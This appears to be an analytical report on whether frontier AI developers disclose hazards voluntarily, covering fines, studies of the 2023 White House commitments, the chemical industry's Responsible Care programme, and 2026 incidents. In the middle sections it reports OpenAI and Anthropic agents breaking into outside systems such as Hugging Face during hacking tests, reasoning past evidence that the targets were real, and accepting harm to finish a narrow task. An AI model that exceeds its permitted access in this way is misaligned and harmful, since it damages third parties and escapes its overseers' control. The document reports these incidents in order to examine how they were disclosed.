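| First violation of California's or New York's frontier AI law | Up to $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act (still a bill), one violation lasting a year | Up to $365 million | 82% |
| EU AI Act, developer with $20 billion turnover | Up to $600 million | 50% |
| EU AI Act, developer with $100 billion turnover | Up to $3 billion | 10% |
| FTC penalty for breaking an earlier order, as Facebook did | $5 billion | 6% |

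The EU rows use the maximum fine for failings such as poor safeguards, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (dpa, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). Regulators rarely impose the maximum. The state fines are negligible in the example, where a $1 million fine costs the developer as much as two and a half hours of delay.

Regulators can also reduce the necessary penalty by raising the chance of detection or shortening the delay. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 60% would cut the penalty from $1.5 billion to $500 million. With detection still at 20%, shortening the delay from a month to a week would cut it to about $350 million.

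### What the sum leaves out

Some people who run AI companies would report a hazard even at a financial loss because they think it is right. Those who care only about money still have more than fines to consider. Customers may leave a company caught hiding something, and officials may treat its next model harshly. If those losses came to $2 billion in the example, hiding the capability would have an expected cost of $400 million, so disclosure would be cheaper even without a fine. But a company loses its reputation only if someone catches it. If the chance of detection were 10%, the expected cost would fall to $200 million, and hiding the capability would again be cheaper than disclosing it.

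Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. This temptation should be weaker in frontier AI than in an industry with hundreds of firms, because each of the half-dozen developers would bear a larger share of any new restrictions.

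Fear of harsher laws can discourage disclosure as well as encourage it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example. A developer might conclude that disclosing an incident leads to new bills. The threat of legislation encourages disclosure only if developers expect Congress to react more strongly to a cover-up than to a disclosure.

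Insurers could discourage developers from hiding dangerous capabilities, since they can often refuse to pay when a policyholder has concealed something important. But no insurer has as much leverage over AI developers as Nuclear Electric has over nuclear power plants.

Employees may matter more because they are likely to know what the company has found. If 22 people know about a hidden result and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^22, or about 20%. With 100 people, it is 63%. But employees don't decide independently, and one dismissal can frighten a whole team. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may have had this effect.

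In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about their systems' risks, and none to tell civil society. Six signed anonymously. A few weeks before the letter, OpenAI had dropped a practice under which departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

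They thought ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after those channels had failed.

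The European Commission has since opened confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations of the AI Act, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). These channels would help an employee who saw a breach of European law much more than one whose company had only broken a voluntary promise.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

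Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

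OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They were also large companies, and most had been among the first to sign, so their scores don't show that membership made them more open.

The scores were highest where disclosure was good for business.

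| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Reports its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Tests for every type of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

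Every company described its model's capabilities, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements with the US government's AI safety institute, got the point for sharing information with the government.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight pledges required public reports. A company might also reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its model's files. For the pledge to protect those files, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which they seem to have counted as 0% in one average and 100% in the other. Both figures are low, but they measure what companies published about their security, which may be much less than what they did.

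The researchers were also generous in giving credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They sometimes rejected companies' own accounts, though. Meta, for example, said it had met the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public.

An earlier review, by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, relied on the companies' answers. In 2024 she asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on testing, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and publishing reports. The two reviews used different evidence and reached similar results, so the pattern is less likely to be an artifact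 of either method.

Some prominent lapses came after the 2025 study's cut-off. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it (a short report on the model) about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI, which had made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card until the next month. Researchers can still learn from a late report, but by then customers have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's explanation may have been fair, since the 2023 pledge covered only models more powerful than a company's best, but it also shows how much disclosure depends on the developer's decision about which models count.

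### When the companies knew about the 2026 incidents

The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents test whether developers disclose something embarrassing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its internal teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. On 9 July its agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

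OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The tests ran at Irregular, the firm whose misconfigured test also let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet.

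| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models first entered an outside system | 9 July | April |
| What led to the discovery | Its own security alert on 19 July | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
| Company knew what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| Told the victims | 21 July (Hugging Face) | 27 July (reached two of the three) |
| Told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Had the victims noticed? | Hugging Face had | The two it reached had not |

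OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed quickly once they knew, but OpenAI took about ten days to find out and Anthropic took at least twelve weeks. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty because Hugging Face was already investigating. Detection was likely, so even a company that cared only about money might have disclosed. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because the first two victims it reached didn't know about the break-ins. Anthropic might still have expected questions, though, because OpenAI's announcement gave people a reason to ask whether other developers had the same problem.

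OpenAI and Anthropic both left things out of their first accounts. OpenAI's (2026) statement of 21 July did not mention the warning signs in May, which the company disclosed on 26 August. A week after the July statement, it added that its models had also entered four accounts on other services. Anthropic at first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two alignment problems: its models had reasoned their way past evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. These could be honest corrections after more investigation, but in both cases the earlier version was more favorable to the company.

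Anthropic had been missing such events partly because it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four came from tests built by the same partner.

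Victims of incidents like these may notice and complain, but a dangerous capability that a company finds in its own tests has no victims yet, so outsiders are less likely to detect it. Developers are therefore probably less candid about capabilities than the record of incidents makes them look.

### The European Commission's questions

European Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 companies in late August. It asked how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market.

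Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that by mid-October the Commission considered the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered inadequate. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as required but that officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

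Nobody has settled whether the AI Act covers these events. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) both reported doubts about whether it applies. One Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If the exemption covers such models, Europe's disclosure rules may not cover the ones that outsiders know least about.

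Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the plans as saying that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has been making voluntary promises for much longer. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

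The codes listed what companies should do but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time researchers examined the programme, the association had expelled no company for falling short.

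Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and type. They combined these into one score per firm and compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved.

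Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than other firms, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which controls for fixed differences between firms. But this method can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that the programme helped its members.

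The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. They also warned that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made those emissions look higher. The programme might also have improved things they did not measure, such as accident prevention.

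They contrasted this with the nuclear industry's institute, INPO, which had twice shown the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. They attributed the difference to INPO's members facing an outside authority with real powers, while Responsible Care's members faced only their peers.

Like Responsible Care, the Accord carries no fines and assesses whether a company has the right processes. But King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners belonged to the program. Nobody has comparable data on what AI models can do.

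In 2002 the chemical industry answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more effective schemes used pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often had third parties check compliance.

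### Is imperfect disclosure better than waiting for rules?

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can reply that people learn more from an early, incomplete account than from a perfect rule that never arrives, and the events of summer 2026 are good evidence for this. Within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had searched its records, found three incidents, warned two of the victims and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI later reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents had discussed with one another. Five days later, Anthropic published rules for outside testers that included confirming that every task can be solved. Anthropic also built simulations based partly on OpenAI's disclosures and thanked the company for sharing them.

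US law required very little of this. A developer that had waited for the FRONTIER Act would still be waiting.

The reply is less convincing when applied to a whole industry over several years. Sharing good practice was one of Responsible Care's main purposes, and the association ran thousands of meetings and workshops, yet members improved no faster than firms outside it. Competitors may have learned more from the 2026 disclosures because these described specific failures in enough detail to act on. Nobody learns anything from a general statement that a company takes security seriously, and a selective figure like Tern-2's score of under 5% is misleading.

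Voluntary disclosure and legislation have also encouraged each other. OpenAI's admission led to a bill in Congress within two days and helped the Commission decide what to ask. But companies may offer disclosure as a reason not to legislate, which is dangerous because a shared code can make good and bad firms look alike to outsiders. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen".

Responsible Care got its first outside verification about thirteen years after it began, following research that depended on compulsory data. The AI companies that signed the Accord are due to hire auditors sooner, less than three and a half years after the first White House pledges. But the auditors will report to the companies' own boards, so independent researchers will still be unable to study AI companies the way King and Lenox studied chemical companies.
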